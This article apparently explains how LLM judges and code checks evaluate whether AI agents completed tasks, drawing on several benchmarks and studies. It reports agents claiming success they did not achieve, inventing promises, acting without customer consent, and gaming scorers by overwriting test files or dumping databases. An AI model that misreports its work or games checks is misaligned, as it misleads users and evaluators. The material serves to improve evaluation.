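# Using an LLM judge to decide whether an agent completed its task

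## Agent runs, tool calls and LLM judges

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works towards a goal over many steps. The model requests an action, such as a database query or a payment. Other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next action. A person can read the record of these steps to decide whether the agent completed its task, but that is slow. Code can inspect the database, but somebody has to write a check for each task, and for some tasks that is hard. So developers often give the record to another LLM, called an LLM judge, and ask it whether the agent completed its task.

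### A run at a refund desk

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk for an online shop to test judges. The run below is a shortened example of such a run, with an invented customer and amounts. The agent receives a message that lena@example.com wants a refund for order 4417. It should check her identity and whether the order qualifies, pay what the shop's policy allows or else pass the case to a colleague, and write to her with the result. The agent makes four tool calls.

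| Step | Tool call | Returned value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer(email="lena@example.com")` | customer C-88 |
| 2 | `lookup_order(order_id="4417")` | headphones, EUR 80.00, buyer C-88 |
| 3 | `check_eligibility(order_id="4417")` | eligible for EUR 72.00, after a 10% restocking fee |
| 4 | `issue_refund(order_id="4417", amount_eur=72.00)` | refund complete |

Then it writes to the customer: "I have refunded EUR 72.00 for your headphones. The other EUR 8.00 is our restocking fee."

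A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction until the agent stops. Each line of the table shows a *tool call* (or API call), which is a request from the agent to a named function that reads or changes the environment. The first three calls only read the environment, while call 4 changes it by moving money. The values in brackets, such as the order number and the amount, are *parameters*, or arguments.

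The *trajectory* is the ordered record of the run: the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study of agents that work with medical records, gives it a compact form that Mohammadi shares almost exactly:

$\tau = (g, s_1, \ldots, s_T, a)$, with $s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t)$

Here $g$ is the task, $a$ is the final answer, and each step $s_t$ holds the agent's reasoning $h_t$, its tool call $c_t$ and the resulting observation $o_t$. In the refund run, $T$ is 4.

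The *final state* is what the environment (database, files, accounts) contains when the run ends. Here it includes a refund of EUR 72.00 against order 4417. The final reply may not match the final state. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked", where the check should be whether the database holds a reservation. If the payment system in the refund run had returned an error at step 4 and the agent had sent the same message anyway, the run would have been a *false success*, meaning that the agent reports completion although the final state shows that it did not do the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. False successes made up 45–48% of the failures where only the agent could operate the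 tools, and 3% in a telecom setting where the customer could act too.

An evaluator compares a run with a *reference*, which can be the expected calls, the right answer or the right end state. With a reference for the end state, a few lines of code can confirm that order 4417 has exactly one refund, of EUR 72.00. This *state check* uses no language model, but it doesn't examine the reply to the customer. In Anthropic's sample grading of a refund task, code confirms that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, while an LLM judge assesses, among other things, whether the agent explained the outcome clearly.

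The literature also uses other names for the same things. Anthropic calls a run a trial, the final state an outcome, and any scoring logic a grader. A trajectory is also called a transcript or trace.

### How a judge produces a verdict

A judge needs a prompt template, a model and a parser. The template is text with gaps in it. A minimal one for the refund desk might read:

```
A support agent received this task:
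{instruction}

It made these tool calls and received these results:
{calls_and_results}

It sent this final reply:
{reply}

Did the agent complete the task? Explain your reasoning.
Then write one last line, either
VERDICT: success
or
VERDICT: failure
```

A program fills in the prompt from the trajectory, sends it to the model and gets text back. The parser turns the last line of that text into a value that other code can count. The reasoning above that line isn't used in the score, but it may help a person who later looks into a strange verdict.

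Evaluators make the verdict easy to find in different ways. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, ask the judge to put it between tags. Mohammadi restricts the model's output to fixed fields. For the judge that reads every step, these are its reasoning, whether the run is faulty, the first faulty step, the type of fault and a confidence from 0.5 to 1. The parser also needs a rule for answers it cannot read. Mohammadi's code would count such an answer as a vote that the run was clean, which could inflate an agent's score without anyone noticing, though no unreadable answer came up in 2,000 verdicts.

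The judge has only the filled template to work from. It cannot open the shop's database unless the evaluator gives it tools. If the template includes only the instruction and the reply, a run that paid out EUR 80.00 but reported EUR 72.00 produces the same prompt as the correct run.

"GPT-4 as a judge" is therefore an incomplete description. The clinical study treats each combination of model, evidence and instruction as a separate condition, but the software that serves the model may matter too. When Mohammadi updated that software and reran the same prompt on the same model, 111 of 400 verdicts changed.

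### Benchmarks, training and live services

In a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, the LLM judge replaces a human grader, and the agent's success rate is the share of runs the judge accepts. Anthropic describes using an LLM judge as typical for conversational agents, since many of their tasks have more than one correct solution and a rigid check would reject some of them.

In training, developers use a judge's verdicts to select the runs a model should learn from, or convert the verdicts into rewards for reinforcement learning. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, tested the selection method on an agent that operates iPhone apps. They collected 737 runs on 80 tasks, had a judge rate every step, and trained the agent only on the steps it rated helpful. On 52 other tasks, the agent's successes rose from 8 to 14, compared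 with 11 when it was trained on all the steps. That difference of three tasks is small, but training with the judge also gave better results in a larger Android experiment. The agent there completed 15 of 96 tasks before training, about 19 after training without the judge, and 26 after training with it.

Screening can start even earlier, with the tasks. *CoEvolve* (2026) uses a model to invent practice tasks for an agent, then validates those tasks against the environment. Removing the validation step lowered results on two benchmarks.

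Judging a live service is harder because there is usually no reference giving the correct end state for new requests. An operator can still run a judge over finished conversations and send the rejected ones to staff. Advani advises against using an LLM judge as the main monitor for false success, and recommends small text classifiers fitted to the service as a first filter.

### Verdicts against the truth

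Suppose an agent makes 20 runs, of which 10 succeed and 10 fail, and a judge accepts 12 of them.

| | Run succeeded (10) | Run failed (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts (12)** | 8 correct acceptances | 4 false positives |
| **Judge rejects (8)** | 2 false negatives | 6 correct rejections |

A *false positive* is a failed run that the judge accepts, and a *false negative* is a successful run that it rejects. *Precision* is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, here 8 of 12, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *flag rate* is the share of a set of runs that the judge marks as faulty. It is 8 of 20, or 40%, for all runs, 60% for the failed runs and 20% for the successful ones. The difference between those last two rates is a better sign that the judge works than either rate alone.

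The errors do not cancel out. By the judge's count the agent succeeds 60% of the time, when the truth is 50%.

Precision also depends on the agent. If the same judge, with unchanged error rates, evaluates a weaker agent that succeeds in 5 runs out of 20, it accepts 4 of the 5 successes and 6 of the 15 failures. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops to 40% because there are more failures for the judge to accept by mistake.

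Whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm depends on how the judge is used. When the judge filters training data, a false positive gives the model a failed run to copy, so Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision. When a rejection makes the agent try again, preliminary results from Pan and colleagues suggest that false negatives do more harm, because the agent redoes a task it had already completed and nearly always fails the second time.

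The definitions above take success as the positive case, but much research on fault detection, including Mohammadi and the clinical study, counts a detected fault as the positive case. In those papers, a "false positive" or "false alarm" is a sound run that the judge flagged, which is a false negative in the table above. A fault that the judge missed is a false negative in those papers and a false positive here.

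Recall also depends, sometimes drastically, on which outcome counts as positive. Mohammadi reports 99% recall for a small judge (8 billion parameters) that flagged 297 of 300 faulty runs. The judge also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its recall is zero if success is the positive case and only the clean runs count as successes. From here on, "positive" means the judge accepted the run, whichever convention the original study followed.

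### Early judges, 2023–2024

Early work on LLM judges was about chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 which of two chat answers was better and compared its choices with people's. The two agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found a weakness that matters for judging agents, which is that GPT-4 can pass wrong answers even on the kind of basic maths problem it can solve itself. On ten maths questions, each judged twice with the answers in swapped order, it passed an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3.

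Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, extended the idea to agents that call tools. Their benchmark, ToolBench, drew on more than 16,000 real web APIs. Because those APIs changed over time and an instruction could have any number of valid solutions, the team did not use a fixed reference for each task. Instead, they wrote ToolEval, which prompted ChatGPT with a set of rules, asked it at least four times about each run and took the majority answer of pass, fail or unsure. It agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass verdicts. However, an agent also passed if it tried every API, got nothing useful back and gave up, so a pass did not always mean that the agent had completed its task. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, found the GPT-3.5 evaluator too unstable and replaced it with GPT-4.

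Pan and colleagues then tested judges on agents that click through websites and phone screens. The judges mostly worked from the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot or a description of it. The best one agreed with human labels on 92.9% of Android runs, and the best on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, agreed with its hand-written tests on 82.1%. But the WebArena agent completed only about 15% of its tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the tests more often, about 85% of the time. The verdicts still carried some information, since letting the agent retry after a rejection raised its success rate by up to 29% in relative terms.

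These judges ran on models that current ones have long overtaken, so their agreement rates are no guide to those of a judge built today. Errors caused by ambiguity depend less on the strength of the model. Pan and colleagues reviewed a sample of wrong verdicts from their GPT-4-based judges and traced about 30% of them to ambiguity in the task or in what counted as success.

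## Deciding what counts as completed, and whether code can check it

"Did the agent complete the task?" can mean several things, so the judge's prompt needs to specify which one applies. It can mean that the environment ended in the right state, for example that order 4417 has exactly one refund of EUR 72.00. It can mean that the agent gave the right answer, which is all there is to check when the task is a question. Or it can mean that the agent reached the right result by permitted steps, in which case a correct refund still fails if the agent never checked who was asking for it.

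### One run, different verdicts

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a run that counts as completed under some of these definitions but not others. The run comes from tau-bench, the forerunner of tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. A customer with a business-class trip from Atlanta to Philadelphia wants to fly a day later, in the cheapest economy seats. The agent finds a connection through New York for $207 and offers to pay the refund to a travel certificate, which the airline's rules don't allow. The customer accepts. The booking system rejects the certificate, so the agent switches to a gift card without asking, and the change goes through. The agent has also told the customer that the second flight leaves at 5 pm, although the tool had returned 23:00.

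| Definition of success | What it requires here | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right final state | The booking has the expected flights, cabin and payment method | Pass |
| Right answer | The customer has the correct departure times | Fail |
| Right result by permitted steps | The customer agreed to the payment method before the agent used it | Fail |

Tau-bench gave this run full marks. An LLM judge with a vague prompt could pass or fail it, and nobody could say which verdict was wrong, because nobody had decided what "complete" meant.

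What counts as completed should depend on the task. In *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues gave agents 600 questions and access to 188 tools. They selected only tool servers that keep no state between questions, so there is no final state worth inspecting, and success means giving the right answer. A judge (OpenAI's o3-mini) compares the agent's answer with a reference answer and ignores differences in format or length. The team deliberately did not specify a correct sequence of calls, because many of the questions can be answered in several valid ways. The judge is told to treat specific external data in an answer as proof that the agent used its tools, so a correct figure is likely to pass however the agent got it.

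That is acceptable for a question about the weather, but not for an agent that can spend a customer's money. For these agents, Cao and colleagues break "permitted steps" down into comparisons between parts of the trajectory. The agent's actions must comply with the policy, and what it tells the customer about the policy must match it. Any prices or dates it reports must match what the tools returned, and if it claims to have done something, the trajectory must contain the call. The last two comparisons catch errors even in a domain with no written policy.

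### How code checks a run

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, combine a check of the final state with a simple check of the answer. In one of their tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The reference contains one action, which is the return of the bottle to a particular credit card, and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64". When the conversation ends, code computes

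$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain both strings. Otherwise they are 0. The agent can phrase its replies as it likes and look up as many orders as it likes, because reading does not change the database.

This comparison is fair only if the task has a single correct outcome, and most of the preparation goes into making sure it does. For example, if the customer's instructions leave out the payment method, the simulated customer may name a different card in each run, and the final databases will differ. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote the instructions, ran an agent, read the trajectory and revised the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined those that the agent rarely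 or never passed. All this work produced only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) allows a task to use any of five criteria: the database comparison, conditions on the final state, ordinary-language conditions on the conversation, required information in the replies, and the presence of the expected actions. The airline and retail tasks kept the older design, in which a pass requires both the right database and the right information in the replies (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

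The telecom tasks use only conditions on the final state. One function sets up the problem, for example by turning on airplane mode on the customer's simulated phone. Another gives the solution, which is to turn it off, and a third tests whether the phone now has service. Because all three are code, Barres and colleagues could automatically test that the condition holds after the whole solution has run and not earlier. They combined 15 groups of these small problems into 2,285 tasks. A condition such as "the phone has service" also allows more end states than a comparison of whole databases, since other differences don't matter.

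The drawback of that tolerance is that a condition on one value cannot catch damage elsewhere. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated versions of nine everyday apps such as Gmail and Venmo, tests for both the required result and unintended changes. *ProST* (2025) explains that its 750 tasks come with hand-written assertions about the final database, all of which must hold. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) says these tests also catch changes that the task did not call for. An agent that paid the right friend but also deleted an unrelated e-mail should therefore fail.

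The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), ranks models on how well they call functions, partly through conversations with several user turns. Kovalenko and Redchych read the scoring code for these conversations from a 2026 release. After each turn, the code runs the agent's calls on one copy of the simulated services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if both copies have the same visible state and the agent's results include every result from the reference calls, in any order. The second condition matters for lookups, which do not change the state. The code also contains a check on the order of the calls, but it is switched off, so BFCL does not compare the agent's path with the reference path call by call.

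| Benchmark | What the code compares | What people prepare for each task |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | The whole final database with the expected one, and the replies with required strings | Customer instructions that allow one outcome, the correct write actions, the strings |
| tau2-bench (telecom) | The final state with stated conditions | Functions for the setup, the solution and the conditions |
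| AppWorld | The final database with assertions, including some about unwanted changes | The assertions |
| BFCL (multi-turn) | The visible state and the returned results after every turn | The starting state, the user's turns, the reference calls for each turn |

All four also need a resettable environment filled with invented customers, orders or files. AppWorld has 1,780 unit tests just to check that its simulated apps work.

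### Faults in the checks

Code applies the same test to every run, which makes its errors systematic. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had faults in how they score outcomes. For example, tau-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, where the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

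The string search has a similar flaw. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, an agent could pass by printing the entire database, because it contained the required text. Using an LLM judge instead doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. WebArena's LLM judge also accepted an empty reply on the benchmark's impossible tasks.

Other checks look for a sign of success that an agent can produce without completing the task. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and times the delay. CVE-Bench checked for this attack by searching the database log for the pause command, but the command could appear there without having run. Zhu and colleagues found that this error in the check inflated agents' performance by 32.5%. In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, agents could overwrite the test files and get a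 perfect score without solving any tasks.

A state check also misses changes to anything it doesn't include in the state. BFCL ignores the file system's current directory, so a wrong change of directory goes unnoticed unless a later call exposes it. Extra calls don't lower the score if the visible state ends up correct, so an agent that deletes a file and recreates it scores the same as one that left it alone. Kovalenko and Redchych rescored BFCL runs and failed those with duplicate writes or with destructive calls that the task didn't require, such as deletions, payments and messages to other people. On the basic set of conversations, the open model Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell from 77.0% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 71.5% to 69.0%, which put Claude ahead.

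BFCL can fail an agent for asking for confirmation that tau-bench's policies require. BFCL's user follows a script and never answers questions, so an agent that asks "Shall I delete this file?" and waits has made no call and fails the turn. Of the 734 turns in the basic set, 322 have a reference solution that deletes, sends, buys or cancels something without asking. In tau-bench, an agent that returns an order without the customer's confirmation has broken the rules. The two benchmarks therefore define success differently, though both report a single success rate. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average, mostly because its clarifying questions now got replies. Requests for permission remained rare. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, Haiku completed only 6 with every such call confirmed, and no other model did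 better.

The errors described so far mostly favour the agent, but checks also reject good work. Cao and colleagues report a run in which a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket. The rules did not allow her to cancel, change the date or add insurance after the purchase. The agent refused all of these and offered her a new booking for $186, which the rules do allow, and she accepted. Her acceptance contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent never made the booking. The run passed because the database was unchanged. If the conversation had continued for one more turn, the permitted booking would have changed the database and reduced the score to zero.

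Yao and colleagues had warned that a pass in tau-bench might be necessary but not sufficient for success. In this case, an agent could also have succeeded without a pass.

Checks can also stop working over time. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, partly on real websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined its 46 Chrome tasks, changes to the websites had broken 13, and the benchmark underestimated a leading agent's performance on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

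Many of these faults are easy to find before anyone relies on the scores. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, including those where the right response is a refusal, and a script that runs the reference solution should pass every task. For state checks, Zhu and colleagues recommend that the reference cover every state a successful run can reach, and that the code also check parts of the environment that should not have changed. They also recommend that the required change be too complex for an agent to make by accident.

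### Successful runs that broke the rules

Better state checks would still miss the run with the wrong departure time, because its final state was correct. Cao and colleagues measured how common such runs are. They ran three models four times on every task in tau-bench's airline and retail domains. GPT-5 then served as the judge, with the policy, the reference and the full transcript in front of it. It checked each run on six points: the four comparisons described earlier, whether the agent respected the customer's wishes, and whether it answered the customer's questions. Their stricter score is

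$U' = U \cdot I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdots I_6$

where $U$ is tau-bench's own verdict and each $I$ is 1 if the run is sound on that point and 0 if not. A single violation brings the product down to zero.

| Agent | Retail: tau-bench score | Retail: stricter score | Airline: tau-bench score | Airline: stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
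| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes that tau-bench reported contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral ranks ahead of Kimi by tau-bench's count but behind it by the stricter count.

These figures come from an LLM judge, GPT-5. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed 124 of them, so there were few false alarms. They read only the flagged runs, however, and any violations that GPT-5 missed would make the true share higher.

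The larger uncertainty is how serious the violations are. In one run, a GPT-5 agent saw in a customer's profile that she had regular membership, then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The colleague could have paid her compensation she wasn't owed. In another, Mistral charged $209 after the customer had agreed to $69. But the count also includes a run in which Kimi flatly stated who may cancel without citing the policy, and four Mistral runs in which the simulation ended before the agent could act. The stricter score treats all of these alike, a limitation Cao and colleagues acknowledge. For Kimi and Mistral, more than half of the violations were wrong or unsupported statements about policy or data, rather than forbidden actions. So the 27–78% is the share of successes with some fault in what the agent said or did, and a smaller, unknown share would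 have cost somebody money.

### Rules and judges compared with experts

If code misses so much, an alternative is to let an LLM judge decide everything. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.) compared the two approaches directly by scoring the official rules of several benchmarks and a set of LLM judges against the same human labels.

The team collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. The tasks range from shopping and forum posts to work on a company's IT platform. Six experts in web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning of each run. They recorded separately whether the run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent kept repeating the same actions. A run could therefore count as a success despite side effects, so the comparison below covers only whether the agent reached the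 right result, not whether its steps were permitted.

A second expert also labelled the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena. In 89.3% of cases, the two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded, so even specialists initially disagreed on about one verdict in ten. They settled unclear cases by discussion. Agreement on the other runs is unknown.

Against these labels, the official rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The judge with the highest precision was GPT-4o when given the final page's accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements that screen readers also use. It had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, slightly better than when it saw a screenshot instead.

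| For every 100 runs that really succeeded | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 56 | 83 |
| Successes rejected | 44 | 17 |
| Failed runs accepted | 11 | 36 |
| Total counted as successes | 67 | 119 |

The rules undercount completed tasks by a third, and the judge overcounts them by about a fifth. Much of the undercounting has trivial causes. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name.

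The rules are better for selecting training examples, although they reject almost half of the good runs, and the judge is better for deciding whether to retry. Neither method's success rate should be reported without a correction. The errors also don't cancel out when one agent is compared with another. On WebArena, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and the agent built on Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The rules gave 25.6% and 29.5%, and the judge gave 50.0% and 52.6%, so both methods wrongly ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher.

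The judge models are old. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came close to it with 68.8% precision, dates from early 2025. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, but a current model may well exceed that. A stronger judge model would not improve the rules, because their faults come from how people wrote them. The quality of the rules also varied widely between benchmarks. On WorkArena, a set of simple office tasks, every run that the rules accepted had succeeded. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web for answers, only a quarter of the accepted runs had succeeded, though that benchmark has just 33 tasks.

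### Code, a judge, or both

A sensible procedure is to write down each condition that a successful run must meet and then decide, condition by condition, who checks it. If the condition has an exact form, such as an amount, a record or a call that must come before another, code should check it. If it depends on the meaning of a text, it should go to a judge. For the refund desk, the list might look like this:

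| Condition | Checked by |
|---|---|
| Order 4417 has exactly one refund, of EUR 72.00 | Code |
| No other order and no customer record has changed | Code |
| The eligibility check came back before the agent issued the refund | Code |
| The reply gives the right amount and explains the restocking fee | Judge |
| The agent promised nothing that the shop's policy rules out | Judge |

The run succeeds only if all five conditions hold. The judge plays no part in deciding the first three, because a persuasive reply shouldn't make up for a missing refund.

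Many tasks have some conditions that code can check and others that need a judge, so they need both methods. A judge can usefully review the code's results in one case, when the code compares text. An answer that names the right park in a full sentence should not fail for its extra words, so an evaluator can send the runs that the code rejects to a judge, and have a person look at any where the judge and the code disagree.

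## Choosing what the judge is shown

A judge has only its prompt to work from, so the evaluator has to include evidence about every condition the judge must check. Each of the usual inputs leaves something out.

| Input | What the judge can check | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Request and final reply | Whether the reply answers the request and makes sense | Everything the agent did, and so whether its claims are true |
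| Full trajectory | The order of the calls, their parameters and the returned values | Changes that no tool reported |
| Summary of the trajectory | The main course of the run | Whatever the summary drops or gets wrong |
| Final screenshot or page text | What the screen displayed at the end | Earlier steps, saved files, anything off the screen |
| Record of database changes | What the run added, altered or deleted | Lookups, the order of the steps, the reply |
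| Live access to the environment | Anything the judge's tools can reach, if it looks | Earlier states, and anything that has changed since the run |

Evaluators can combine these inputs, but a longer prompt costs more and doesn't always give better verdicts.

### What the reply leaves out

The shortest input a judge can be given is the request and the final reply. Mohammadi used the simulated refund desk to produce runs with exactly one known fault each, to measure what a judge misses when it sees only these.

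A script plays the agent and follows the same procedure as in the refund run, but also reads the item's refund policy before checking eligibility. Some customers are due a full refund and some a refund minus a restocking fee. The script refers the others to a colleague, because they are too late, bought a non-refundable item, ask about somebody else's order or already have their money back. The shop's software, like a real payment system, pays a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, so an agent can break the procedure and still pay the right amount.

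To create a faulty run, a program changes one step of a correct run and replays the calls in a fresh copy of the shop, so the tool responses are real. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 for each type of fault.

| Type of fault | What the program changes | Right refund or referral in the end? | Different reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
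| Invented parameter | It requests the policy for a product code that doesn't exist | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | It refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Only if the full price was due | No |
| Ignored result | It refunds the full price although the check authorised less | No | No |
| Early stop | It stops before acting and writes that it is looking into the matter | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | It adds a sentence to the reply that no tool result supports | Yes | Yes |

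Every faulty run has a clean twin, the correct run from which the program made it. Mohammadi uses the twins to calculate *paired discrimination*, which is the judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on their clean twins:

$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_i^{0}) \right]$

Here $\tau_i$ is a faulty run, $\tau_i^{0}$ is its twin, and $f$ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. A judge scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no twin, and 0 if it flags every run or none.

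The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, an open model that runs on a workstation. In one set-up, it received only the request and the reply, and was instructed to flag a run only if the reply itself gave a reason to. In the other, it received every step and had to check each one against the procedure.

| Type of fault | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: paired discrimination | All steps: flagged | All steps: paired discrimination |
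|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented parameter | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The reply-only judge catches none of the ignored results, although the first column of figures alone might suggest that it catches three quarters of them. The first four types of fault leave the reply unchanged, so the faulty run and its twin produce the same prompt. With the model's randomness switched off, the same prompt should give the same verdict, and it did in all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare. With randomness switched on, the two verdicts might differ by chance, but the judge would be equally likely to flag either run.

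The 34–76% comes from the judge's general tendency to flag certain kinds of reply. It flagged most correct replies that announced a refund but few that referred the case to a colleague. Skipped checks and ignored results had the highest rates because they occur only where a refund is due.

A stronger model would not change this, because the argument holds for any judge whose verdict depends only on the request and the reply. Sorting the faults by their consequences doesn't help much either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing referral, and 45% of the others, but these rates overstate how well it detects faults because it also flagged clean twins. Subtracting the flag rate on the clean twins leaves 39 percentage points for the first group and 5 for the second, and all of the 39 points come from early stops.

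When shown all the agent's steps, the same model flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs.

### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

The two set-ups differed in both their instructions and what the judge saw. In a follow-up, Mohammadi tested all four combinations of instructions and material shown on the same model, using a newer version of the software that serves it. The table gives the paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

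| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| All steps and the reply | +0.69 | +1.00 |

(The −0.01 comes from a single pair in which the software returned different verdicts for the same prompt.)

The judge detected nothing without the agent's steps, and its instruction affected how much it flagged. When it saw all the steps but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged every refund that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount. It missed 18 of the 50 invented parameters and 44 of the 50 wrong tool calls, which did no damage in these runs. The narrower instruction would have been enough for an evaluator who cares only about improper payments.

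Neither instruction made the judge reliable on invented promises. In one run the agent wrote "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The step-checking judge had been told that a reply may assert only what the tool results support, but it found all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. In the original test it flagged all eight promises of a voucher but only one of the 42 that used the other three invented sentences, so most of its +0.18 depends on one wording. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

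The prompt contained the evidence needed to catch these promises. An evaluator could therefore ask a separate question about the reply, such as whether each claim in it has a supporting tool result. Mohammadi did not test a separate check.

The perfect score on the first four types will probably not carry over to real agents. The injected faults are single, clean edits. In 75 of the runs with a wrong payment, the reply still states the authorised amount, which contradicts the steps and gives the judge an extra clue. When Mohammadi used Qwen2.5 14B as the agent in 60 runs, all 20 of its replies about refunds stated the amount it had actually refunded. A rule checker flagged 13 of the 60 runs, all because the agent stopped early.

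| Real agent runs | Reply-only judge flagged | Step-checking judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 13 that the rule checker faulted | 11 | 6 |
| 47 that it passed | 18 | 4 |

The step-checking judge missed seven runs in which the agent only looked up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a solution. There were so few faulty runs, and the rule checker cannot recognise two of the six fault types, so the table doesn't establish which judge is better on real runs. It does suggest that the step-checking judge's advantage depends on which faults an agent makes. The study also used only one simulated shop and two small local models, one of them the 8-billion-parameter judge that flagged every clean run.

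### Screenshots and page text

For agents that operate a browser, the judge usually gets the agent's account of its steps and some view of the last page. Lù and colleagues tested a judge built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They added the page text (the accessibility tree), the final screenshot, both or neither, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of their experts.

| Added to the agent's account | Precision | Recall |
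|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Page text | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

The judge recognised 12 percentage points more of the successful runs (higher recall) with page text than with a screenshot, but its acceptances were slightly more likely to be correct (higher precision) with the screenshot. Showing it both gave lower precision than the screenshot alone and lower recall than the text alone. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracted the judge. The differences in precision are small, though, and which input gives higher precision depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini had higher precision with a screenshot than with page text, but GPT-4o did not.

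The right input also depends on the question. When the same judge had to report whether the agent kept repeating its actions, it found 59% of the repetitive runs when given neither text nor screenshot, but only 19% when given the screenshot. A screenshot of the last page doesn't help in spotting a loop, and it may have distracted the judge from the list of actions.

Without a view of the page, a judge has to rely on the agent's account of what happened. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this was the one requested, and the judge agreed. *AgentRewardBench* contains several errors like this. *EVIDENT* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate screens, guards against them by having the judge work in two steps. The judge must first list only what the screenshots display, such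 as prices, dates, filters and selected buttons, without deciding whether the task succeeded. It then compares the agent's answer with that list. The judge can't treat anything in the agent's reasoning as evidence unless it is visible on a screen.

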